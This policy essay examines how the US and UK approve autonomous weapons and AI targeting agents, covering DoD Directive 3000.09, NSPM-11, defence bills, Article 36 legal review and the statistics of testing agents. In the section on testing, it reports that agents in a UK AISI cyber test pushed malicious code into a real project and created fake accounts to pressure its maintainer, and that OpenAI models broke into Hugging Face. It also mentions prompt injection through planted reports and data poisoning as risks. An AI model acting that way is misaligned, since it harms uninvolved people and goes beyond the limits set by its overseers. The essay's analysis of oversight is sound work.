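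The way a unit uses a weapon can also change its category. The Altius drone, made by the American defence company Anduril, can carry out an entire attack by itself while an operator supervises. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision to attack, so in practice the Altius was running as a semi-autonomous weapon. People disagree about how Turkey's Kargu-2 drone has been used. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya without a data link between operator and munition, and some analysts concluded that it had operated autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

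If a setting or a change in procedure can turn one kind of weapon into another, inspecting the hardware won't show whether the weapon had the right approval. The Department of Defense has two rules that address part of this problem. A weapon intended to have an autonomous mode doesn't qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons just because it also has a semi-autonomous mode. Commanders also need specific approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside an exemption. The second rule still relies on a commander noticing, in the middle of a war, that a change needs approval.

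### How much human judgment?

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force, but it doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called the term flexible and explained that the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

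A commander can exercise human judgment in this sense without controlling the weapon manually. The commander might study the area, decide that any radar found there will be a lawful target, and launch the munition for a limited time. Nobody needs to approve the final dive. The Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

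The directive defines a class of weapons that don't need a person to select or approve each target, and explains how a service can get permission to field them. Pentagon officials have sometimes made this unclear. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news site NOTUS, cites an unnamed defence official who said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That phrase normally means that a person selects or approves each target.

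Flexibility is useful because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while planners may have days to decide whether to strike a bridge. A fixed rule suited to the bridge could prevent the crew from responding in time. But flexibility also leaves reviewers with no measure of when human judgment is sufficient, so two conscientious reviewers could disagree about the same munition without either misreading the policy.

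Some of the related design rules are much easier to test. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Testers can send the weapon towards the edge of its permitted area and see whether it turns back. Its controls must also be easy for trained operators to understand and show the system's status, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

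The directive's definition of failure is also broad. It covers failures caused by enemy decoys, jamming, human error and unexpected situations, as well as faulty parts. If the munition worked exactly as its engineers intended but dived into an airport radar that the commander never meant to attack, that would be an unintended engagement. The services have to reduce the risk of such attacks to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable. The standard allows some risk, since the lowest possible level would be that of a weapon that never attacked anything.

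### Changes, monitoring and operator training

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon covered by the directive must go through developmental and operational tests, whichever route the department uses to buy it. Testers look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which arises from the interaction of the system's parts. They also attack the software as a hacker would. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly with new data.

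That speed is useful, but reprogramming can introduce faults. Suppose an enemy changes its radar signals and engineers update the munition's library within a week. The update might help the munition find the new signals but make it worse at rejecting civilian ones. The Department of Defense therefore requires appropriate tests of changes made after the initial operational test, to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. A new operating state, such as a new search mode, may need its own tests. A bigger change to how the system moves between states may require repeating the operational test on the whole weapon.

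The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the places where it may be used. The weapon's software could stay the same for five years while a small port near where a commander wants to use it fills up with civilian radars. The old test results would still be accurate, but they would no longer reflect the conditions there.

Approving a weapon also involves qualifying its operators. The services must certify that they have trained operators in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics, so that operators can exercise judgment and follow the law of war. Training must cover the limits of the weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Commanders may use the weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and operator training, so letting an untrained crew use an approved munition would break the policy.

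### Senior review

Most autonomous US weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development starts. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer. The weapons need approval again before fielding, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports the officials.

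The officials first examine a design and a set of plans. For the munition, they'd check that commanders could limit where and when it attacks, that its targeting logic and planned use account for the risk to non-targets, and that its developers have a credible plan for testing it. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review. Rejecting a bad idea is easier at this stage, before thousands of jobs depend on it.

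Plans are no longer enough by the time a weapon is fielded. Officials must verify that the controls and training have been shown to work, that engineers have built in the security protections, and that testers have assessed performance in realistic conditions, including possible enemy interference. Tests must also have shown that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. Lawyers must have finished their review, and the service needs a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's data, use and surroundings.

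Calling a weapon a prototype doesn't exempt it from this second review. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, whatever programme it came from, and excludes only tests, exercises and experiments.

An approval can cover later versions, but the services need a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" and take the weapon outside the earlier approval. Retraining the radar munition to hunt trucks would clearly need a new review. An update that keeps the same target but changes the software that recognises it is harder to classify. The directive has no numerical test for a substantial difference, and a programme office that wants to ship an update has a reason to judge the difference small.

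The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must now notify Congress of these waivers. The department must also report changes to the directive within 30 days and submit a report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The public can see much less. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Senior officials haven't publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons at all. There is no public record of how many weapons officials have reviewed, rejected or sent back for changes. The Government Accountability Office could show that the Navy's system was failing by counting expired certificates. Nobody outside government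 can check this review in the same way, so almost the only evidence that it is strict is the written procedure.

### Exemptions and exclusions

Some weapons need no senior review but must still follow the directive's other rules. Semi-autonomous weapons are the largest group. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks are also exempt if they target only equipment. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. The Navy's Phalanx gun illustrates why these exemptions exist. The decision to fire has to be fast, and the target is usually a missile heading straight for the ship.

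Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. A system that jams an enemy radio might qualify. The Department of Defense expects programmes to document why an exemption applies, both before formal development and before fielding, which leaves a record that can be checked later.

Other things fall outside the directive altogether:

- autonomous and semi-autonomous cyber capabilities
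- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The law of war and other military rules still apply to many of the excluded systems, and some of the exclusions are uncontroversial because the systems, such as unguided shells, make no decisions. But an unarmed drone could misidentify a truck and send its location to a missile crew, and the directive still wouldn't cover the drone even though its mistake led to the attack. The exclusion for systems that aren't weapons creates the same problem for the targeting agent on the example staff.

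### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a yearly review to keep up with AI. The 2012 directive, by contrast, was not reissued until 2023.

The Pentagon had released no updated text by early December 2026. It may have missed the deadline or revised the text without releasing it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public one.

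The order sets only a general direction for the update. The update must support the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit a wider policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment while making sure that systems are reliable and controllable. Those aims can coexist, but a revision could mainly emphasize either speed or control and still satisfy the order's wording.

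Before the deadline, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that the department might move too fast without thinking through the consequences. He had written to Hegseth for information about the update but had not yet received a reply. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, was more concerned that any policy could be out of date within six months.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He said that the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology and that the military would prioritise reliability in its weapons. Troops have strong reasons to reject a munition that might attack their own radar, but weaker ones when the likely victims are strangers in another country. Horowitz still wanted Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law.

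Researchers have suggested more specific changes. Just Security recommended clearer limits on a "specific target group", which would help with the scattered tanks. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Senior officials would then have to examine some systems that carry no explosives.

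### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could also put parts of the directive into law. It would usually do this through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026, five days after the president's order. Most of the draft's language on autonomy came from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority agreed to include it.

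According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would put the existing review process into statute, along with criteria for testing. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but it would need Congress to change a statute. The draft still largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

It would also give more detail about human control. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. If the munition hit the wrong radar, investigators could use those records to find out whether the signal library, the sensor or the commander's instructions were at fault.

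These provisions describe the controls a person should have, but not what the person must know or consider before using them, such as when to press a stop button. NOTUS likewise reports that the draft never explains what would count as an appropriate level of human judgment.

The draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of its most useful parts, because a weapon that almost attacks the wrong target leaves no damage, and the unit may have little reason to report it. Collecting such cases across the services could reveal a pattern that no single unit or test had found. The operational test office would have to ensure that covered weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, even though the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

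The committee's draft would firmly ban the military from using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made in a separate bill, to ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets.

The House version contains less on autonomous weapons. It passed on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier. Most Democratic opposition in both chambers concerned the war in Iran, so neither vote is a good measure of support for the rules on autonomy.

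The bill was still unfinished on 3 December, when Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step towards combining it with a measure to keep the government open after 11 December, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Thune said the defence bill was in good enough shape to pass if it was combined with another bill. Negotiators had not yet released the text, so it was unclear how many of the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons remained.

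## What approval does a general-purpose agent get today?

In the United States, the targeting agent on the example staff could start work without a qualification or a weapons review. The military would still have to buy it, put it through a security check and follow some departmental guidance on AI. None of these requirements sets a standard for how well the agent chooses targets.

### Why neither system applies

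The captain needs a clearance, a training record and a commander's written designation. Those rules apply to people, and no regulation requires a commander to open a training record for software. The officers who use the agent may need training, but their training does not qualify the agent.

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply either. The agent only drafts orders for a commander to sign, so it isn't a weapon system and no senior official has to review it.

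The remaining possible approval is a legal review. American policy requires one for weapons and weapon systems, but not for other means or methods of warfare, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). Software can count as part of a weapon system if it is integral to it. Buchan, a law professor at the University of Reading, would treat the whole of Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system, because an unbroken chain runs from spotting a missile to intercepting it. The agent has no such unbroken chain, because the process stops for a commander's signature. A 1979 US Army definition that Buchan quotes was narrower, covering only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect.

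An administrator at the headquarters could change the answer in a minute by letting the agent send certain orders straight to a munition, because the combination would then select and engage targets by itself. The person's role can also shrink without any change to the software. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, can turn a person into a passive approver. Under the directive, a commander who signs forty of the agent's orders in an hour still counts as the one who decides.

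### Is the agent a "means of warfare"?

Article 36 is broader than American policy because it covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, but the treaty defines none of these terms. Lawyers traditionally read "means and methods" together, taking the means to be a weapon's design and the method to be how forces expect to use it. On that reading, an agent that only makes proposals needs no review.

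In 2003 Justin McClelland, an officer who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, offered a broader definition. A means of warfare could be equipment that isn't a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it. Klonowska (2022), then a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, builds on this to argue that states should review some decision-support systems. She proposes four criteria:

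- The tool or its intended use could lead to a breach of international law.
- It forms an integral part of critical military decisions, such as targeting.
- It interprets or filters information instead of just displaying it.
- Its intended use is in the conduct of hostilities.

The staff agent meets all four, but the same model set up to process leave requests fails at least the last. A review would therefore apply to a particular configuration and use of a model. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) recommends that regulators take the same approach.

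Klonowska gives the example of facial-recognition software that tends to misidentify some women. Even if the error rate is small and a person makes every final decision, the errors can lead to unlawful attacks if a staff relies on the software throughout its work and gradually loses the skill of checking it. Her longer treatment, *Article 36* (2022), describes such systems as contributing to the "co-production of hostilities".

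Buchan reaches a similar conclusion by looking at Israeli software used in Gaza. According to press reports Buchan cites, Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Human analysts check the results and officers make the final decisions. Buchan still counts all three as means of warfare because they help operators find enemy forces and structures. Buchan doesn't count software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

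The narrower reading has practical advantages. If influencing targeting were enough to require review, weather forecasts and persuasive intelligence officers would qualify too, and the list of things to review would have no obvious end. A recommendation harms nobody until a person acts on it, and the law of war already binds that person. In 2017, the Netherlands and Switzerland told other states that what counts as a means of warfare, apart from weapons, was "up for debate".

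Klonowska's third criterion deals with part of this objection, because a video feed shows the commander a bridge, while the agent recommends bombing it. She also points to cyber operations, where many states now review software that looks nothing like a traditional weapon. That comparison is weaker, since a cyber weapon does the damage itself and a targeting agent doesn't.

The broader reading better fits the purpose of Article 36, which is for lawyers to find problems before a force depends on the equipment. A state that adopted it might still gain less than it hoped. When a reviewer can't predict an AI system's behaviour, Buchan suggests conditions such as keeping it under direct human control, but a human already signs the staff agent's orders. To add anything, the reviewer would have to specify how long the commander gets to check a proposal and with what evidence.

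Updates also complicate approval. Buchan thinks a state must repeat its review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't count, but modifying defensive software so that it can attack enemy networks would. Replacing an agent's language model is harder to classify. The agent would still read the same reports and draft the same kind of order, so its function wouldn't have changed, but it might choose different targets. Australia's official guide avoids some of this problem for autonomous weapons by continuing legal review throughout their service life.

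Article 36 doesn't bind the United States, but Buchan argues that Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war, also requires a review before fielding. The United States has joined those conventions, but it denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, so this argument is unlikely to delay the agent's delivery to an American commander.

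### Contract terms and the 30-day target

The Pentagon sets conditions when it buys a model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth laid out several in the 9 January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy requires the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and makes meeting that target a "primary procurement criterion".

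Another criterion is objectivity, by which Hegseth means that developers haven't given a model ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Contracts for AI services must also allow "any lawful use", a demand central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A buyer learns from these requirements that the model is recent and that the vendor's usage policy won't stop it from helping to plan a lawful strike, but not whether the plan is any good.

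The case for replacing models quickly is reasonable. Complete paperwork doesn't make an old model that often misreads reports any safer, and an enemy may be using a newer one. But a staff needs time to learn how a model behaves, including the mistakes it tends to make, and monthly replacement would leave little time to do so.

The strategy lists authorities to operate, test and evaluation, and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

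This policy applies to agents like the one on the example staff. One of the strategy's seven priority projects, Agent Network, develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use these systems and how the systems affect missions. Heavy use could just mean that the agent saves time. The effect on missions is a better measure, but only if someone counts the strikes that hit the wrong place.

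Buyers may also lack the expertise to question a vendor. Officials at several federal agencies had trouble getting access to AI specialists who could evaluate contractors' proposals, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

### Permission to run on the network

Before software runs on a military network, a designated official normally has to sign an authority to operate, accepting the remaining security risk. Assessors look at things like who can log in, how the system encrypts data, whether it keeps logs and how quickly its owners fix known flaws. For the agent, they should also ask whether it can open files its user isn't cleared to read, and whether an enemy could plant a report with hidden instructions that the model would follow.

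In the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress requires a security framework for AI that covers tampering and data poisoning, which is the corruption of the data a model learns from (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The department must weigh the security benefits against how much the framework would slow AI down.

Security matters a great deal, because an agent that leaks strike plans is dangerous however good the plans are. But two versions of the agent running on the same servers with the same access controls could receive the same authority to operate, even if one gives proper weight to the market beside the bridge and the other ignores it.

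Hegseth's strategy also calls for rapid reciprocity, in which one organisation accepts another's authorisation instead of repeating the work. This makes sense for encryption, which works the same way everywhere, but it would be a poor way to approve an agent's judgment, because each headquarters gives the agent its own instructions, tools and reports.

### The guidance on responsible AI

The Pentagon's own AI guidance comes closest to covering how well the agent works. In 2020 the department adopted ethical principles under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In 2022 it published a plan with 64 lines of effort for putting them into practice. GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the chief digital and AI office writes the guidance while the services and other defence organisations carry it out, so the organisation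 that wants the agent does much of the checking.

GAO found that 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete by April 2026, and that in February the division responsible for the work had filled three of its ten authorised positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A council that was supposed to help organisations with these problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

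GAO also asked ten defence organisations about one AI project each. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the department's responsible-AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four hadn't identified operational risks. Seven said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three didn't know whether they would. Ten projects can't represent the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, and the respondents were describing their own work. Still, an office that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system can hardly promise a commander that someone will notice when the system's advice gets worse.

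The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to staff the division properly and give the council a charter, but officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

### Assurance and accountability in NSPM-11

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, sets more demanding goals. It requires national security agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and a robust one keeps performing when conditions change. Users can shape a steerable system's behaviour towards a set of objectives. People can monitor a controllable system's results and correct them.

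These definitions suit a radar receiver well, but applying them to the agent requires first deciding what counts as a failure. If the agent recommends the northern bridge and an experienced planner prefers the southern one, either may be right, or both choices may be defensible. The memorandum leaves that problem to the test writers. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. The methods may be classified.

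One contract requirement would bar companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An official would therefore have to approve any significant update to the agent's model, and that would be an obvious time to test the agent again. A 30-day target for fielding new models would leave little time for the tests.

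The memorandum's accountability clause is narrower than its title suggests. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, but doesn't specifically mention a mistaken strike. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, reads the memorandum more generously, as affirming that commanders are responsible for using AI appropriately. In the joint commentary *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, both see value in the memorandum's approach. Nguyen stresses that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and Horowitz doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry the policy out.

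### The assessments Congress ordered

In section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress required something closer to a standard examination for models. A Pentagon team must develop a common framework for assessing AI that covers performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The depth of an assessment will depend on the risk of the intended use, so a targeting agent should be assessed more thoroughly than a program that drafts emails.

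But the team has until June 2027 to finish the framework, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers release new models many times a year, so a headquarters could replace the agent's model repeatedly before anyone assesses the original. Congress also set no minimum performance standard. Basumallik and colleagues consider this understandable, because a threshold written into law could soon be out of date, but they criticise the act for leaving terms such as "use case-based risk" undefined.

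Under the act, a system is "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. The act also excludes systems used solely for research or testing. If the department counts the agent as part of Maven, which has more than 100,000 users, the agent meets the threshold. If it counts the agent separately and only twelve planners use it, the mandatory assessment doesn't apply. Yet twelve planners can propose a great many targets, and the number of users is a poor measure of how much harm a bad proposal could do.

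### Britain's approach

Britain has a smaller gap in coverage. The Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons. It requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams to assess ethical risks. The directive would cover the staff agent even though the agent can't fire anything.

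Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I. Under McClelland's definition of a means of warfare, the agent would be subject to a British legal review, although an article by one officer doesn't settle government policy. The ministry said in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to a further review. That rule is stricter than Buchan's test of material change, and if lawyers applied it to the agent, they could have to review it very often.

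A British commander could therefore expect a named official to have considered the agent's risks. But JSP 936 doesn't set a pass mark for choosing between two bridges, so the official would still need a way to measure the agent's judgment.

### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

The CSIS proposal to rewrite the American definition of an autonomous weapon system would close part of the gap. In it, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials focus too much on the drone or munition that delivers the explosion. Increasingly, software combines the sensor feeds, assigns the targets and decides when to strike, and the drone carries out the decision. They would therefore define such a system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

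Bondar and Mande draw heavily on the war in Ukraine. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and coordinates them with software called Delta. They expect such software to start making attack decisions without a human operator soon. They want the United States to experiment with more autonomy immediately, but also to evaluate the software systematically, so that the military knows where it fails before giving it more freedom.

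Their definition would deal well with Crootof's hypothetical network of sensors and drones. Senior officials would have to examine the software that ties the parts together. But the definition still depends on whether a person intervenes before the attack, so it leaves out the agent on the example staff:

| System | Autonomous weapon under the current directive? | Under the CSIS definition? | Subject to Article 36 review, as Buchan reads it? |
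|---|---|---|---|
| Munition that hunts for radars | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that picks targets and sends drones to attack them | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that proposes targets for a commander to approve | No | No | Yes |
| Navigation software | No | No | No |

In a broader description of their change, Bondar and Mande write that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include the staff agent, but might also include one that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. The Pentagon would need a way to separate the two. Klonowska's criteria would do this better than the CSIS definition because they are based on the part the software plays in a targeting decision, not just on whether a person approves the result.

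The Pentagon could also treat the agent and the munition it sends as one semi-autonomous weapon, because a commander chooses each target. The three senior officials wouldn't need to review it, but the directive would require a legal review, developmental and operational tests, and trained operators. That would be much better than a security check and a contract. But the operational testers' manual doesn't yet cover language models.

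## What happens if an agent is tested as a weapon?

If the Pentagon treated the staff agent and the munition it sends as one semi-autonomous weapon, and extended its test manual to cover language models, testers would put the agent through the same kind of trials as the munition. They could collect a lot of evidence cheaply, but its value would depend on assumptions that usually hold for a munition and often fail for an agent.

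### What a weapon test takes for granted

A weapon test starts with a specified function. The radar-hunting munition has to find a transmitter that matches its library and dive into it. The agent has to propose lawful and worthwhile targets, which describes a job but doesn't specify what counts as a correct answer. Testers have this problem even with simpler AI. A National Academies committee advising the US Air Force reports in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that speakers wanted test requirements to reflect what users need, but admitted that comprehensive requirements are hard to write.

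Testers also assume that they can limit what a system encounters and affects during a test. The munition encounters weather, terrain and radio signals, and a range safety officer can keep people out of its way. But the agent's inputs can include anything that anyone writes in a report or a request, and a realistic test has to give it working tools, which may let it act outside the test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity test so that they would have the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs in July 2026, agents acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures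 in AISI's incident* (2026). It caused no real-world harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing that same month.

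A third assumption is that the configuration does not change after testing. A munition that passes its tests in March and is stored until June still has the same software, but an administrator can change an agent's instructions within an hour.

Finally, testers need failures they can count. A munition that dives into the wrong transmitter has clearly failed. Some of the agent's failures are just as clear, such as citing a report that doesn't exist or miscopying a coordinate. But testers can't reliably count errors of judgment when experienced planners disagree about which proposals were errors.

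### What a clean run proves

Suppose for now that the agent fails each trial with the same unknown probability *p*, and that no trial affects another. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 1%, it would get through 300 trials about 5% of the time, so 300 trials without a failure are good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

Testers can turn this into an upper bound by finding the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

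(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In the last column below, copies of the agent draft a total of 1,000 proposals a day.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/*n* | Bad proposals the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | About 10 a day |
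| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | About one a day |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | About one every 10 days |

The 95% describes the test method, which produces a clean run less than 5% of the time if the agent's true failure rate is above the bound. It isn't the probability that the failure rate is below the bound, because that also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

One failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials. If the testers correct the fault, they can't keep the other 299 results, because the correction changes the agent.

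By this measure, militaries have very little evidence about the people they qualify. A JTAC who completes the required 12 controls without a failure has shown only that his or her failure rate is probably below 22%. Instructors assume that people will generalise from a small, varied sample, but testers can't safely assume this about an agent, so they need far more trials.

### When the trials aren't independent

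Repeating a task is an easy way to get more trials, but it may add little information. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its success depended mostly on which task it got.

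Suppose testers write 50 targeting scenarios and run each one 60 times without a failure. They have 3,000 runs, and the formula gives a bound of 0.1%. If the scenario completely determines the result, though, they have only 50 independent trials and the bound is 5.8%. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. METR's GPT-5 figures imply a ρ of about two-thirds, if the agent had an even chance on each task in the mixed group. The 3,000 runs would then be worth about 75 independent ones, for a bound of roughly 4%. That's only a rough guide, since the staff agent may behave differently, but it shows why 3,000 different scenarios are worth much more than 3,000 runs.

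Copies of the agent are not independent in service either. If a hundred officers each have a 1% chance of misreading a certain kind of report, perhaps one of them will, but a hundred copies of the agent may all misread it at the same time if they share a flaw that the report triggers.

### When the conditions change or an enemy chooses them

The bound applies only to conditions like those the testers sampled. Suppose 2% of real requests involve something the tests left out, such as a hospital that has moved into a school, and the agent gets half of those wrong. Its failure rate in service is then at least 1%, a hundred times the bound from 30,000 clean trials. More trials of the same kind won't reveal this. Nobody has a complete list of the situations that can arise in open-ended work, so testers can't say how large the untested share is.

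An enemy makes this worse by searching for the cases missing from the test. Suppose one report in a million contains wording that makes the agent propose the wrong building. A random sample of 30,000 reports has only about a 3% chance of including such a report. An enemy who discovers that wording can put it in every report the agent is likely to read.

Munitions have the same weakness, since an enemy can fool them with decoys. But the agent takes in language, which allows far more ways to mislead it than the one narrow kind of signal a radar receiver takes in. Testers should attack the agent themselves, and any weakness they find is useful. If they find none, they can't apply the 3/*n* rule, because their attempts aren't a random sample of what an enemy might try.

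Graders can also make mistakes. If they notice only half of the agent's bad proposals, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Grading is also slow. At half an hour per proposal, one person would need 1,500 hours to grade 3,000 proposals and 15,000 hours to grade 30,000, though the agent might produce them all overnight.

### New models, instructions and tools

Changing any part of the configuration can change what the agent proposes. If a developer replaces the model, the agent may interpret the same instructions differently. If an officer adds the instruction "propose at least ten targets a day", the agent may include weaker targets on quiet days. A new search tool gives the agent more information but also creates another place where an enemy could plant a false report.

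The agent's memory can change its behaviour without anyone deciding to change it. If the software saves notes from earlier sessions and adds them to later requests, the agent that planners use in June may behave differently from the one that testers examined in March. Administrators can prevent this by clearing the memory on a schedule, but they then lose anything useful in it.

Strictly, the count of clean trials returns to zero each time the agent changes. In practice, old results still provide some evidence about a slightly altered agent, but nobody can state in advance how much. A one-line instruction may affect its behavior more than a new model does. The National Academies committee heard that an AI system's performance could change significantly with every update. Its report calls for regression testing after retraining, which means rerunning earlier tests to see whether anything that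 used to work has broken.

A military could match the retest to the change:

| Change | Example | Reasonable retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor supplies a new version | Full test, including cases the vendor hasn't seen |
| Instructions | An officer sets a daily minimum of proposals | Earlier cases, plus new ones aimed at the change |
| Tool that reads | The agent can search another database | Earlier cases, plus some with planted false reports |
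| Tool that acts | The agent can send orders to a munition | Full test and a new weapons review |
| Memory | Notes build up between sessions | Scheduled reset, or regular retests with the notes in place |
| Surroundings | The headquarters starts work in another region | New cases from that region |

Testers should compare the old and new versions case by case, because versions with the same score can fail in different ways. If each passes 2,990 of 3,000 cases, the old version's ten failures might all be badly formatted orders, while the new version's ten might all be proposals that overlooked civilians.

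Retests also take time. METR says it usually runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. This could in theory be done in a day, but it takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious results. Hegseth's strategy calls for new models to be ready for use within 30 days, and testing could use up half of that time. A headquarters that changed models every month and wanted the bound from 30,000 clean trials would need to run about 1,000 new trials a day, indefinitely.

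However, the National Academies committee doesn't want the Air Force to treat AI like hardware. It warns that rigid requirements would delay useful systems and could lead the service to reject one that did better than expected overall but missed a narrow target. It recommends continuous testing, with designers, testers and users working closely together. That suits an agent much better than one large test before approval, but it also means approval is never final.

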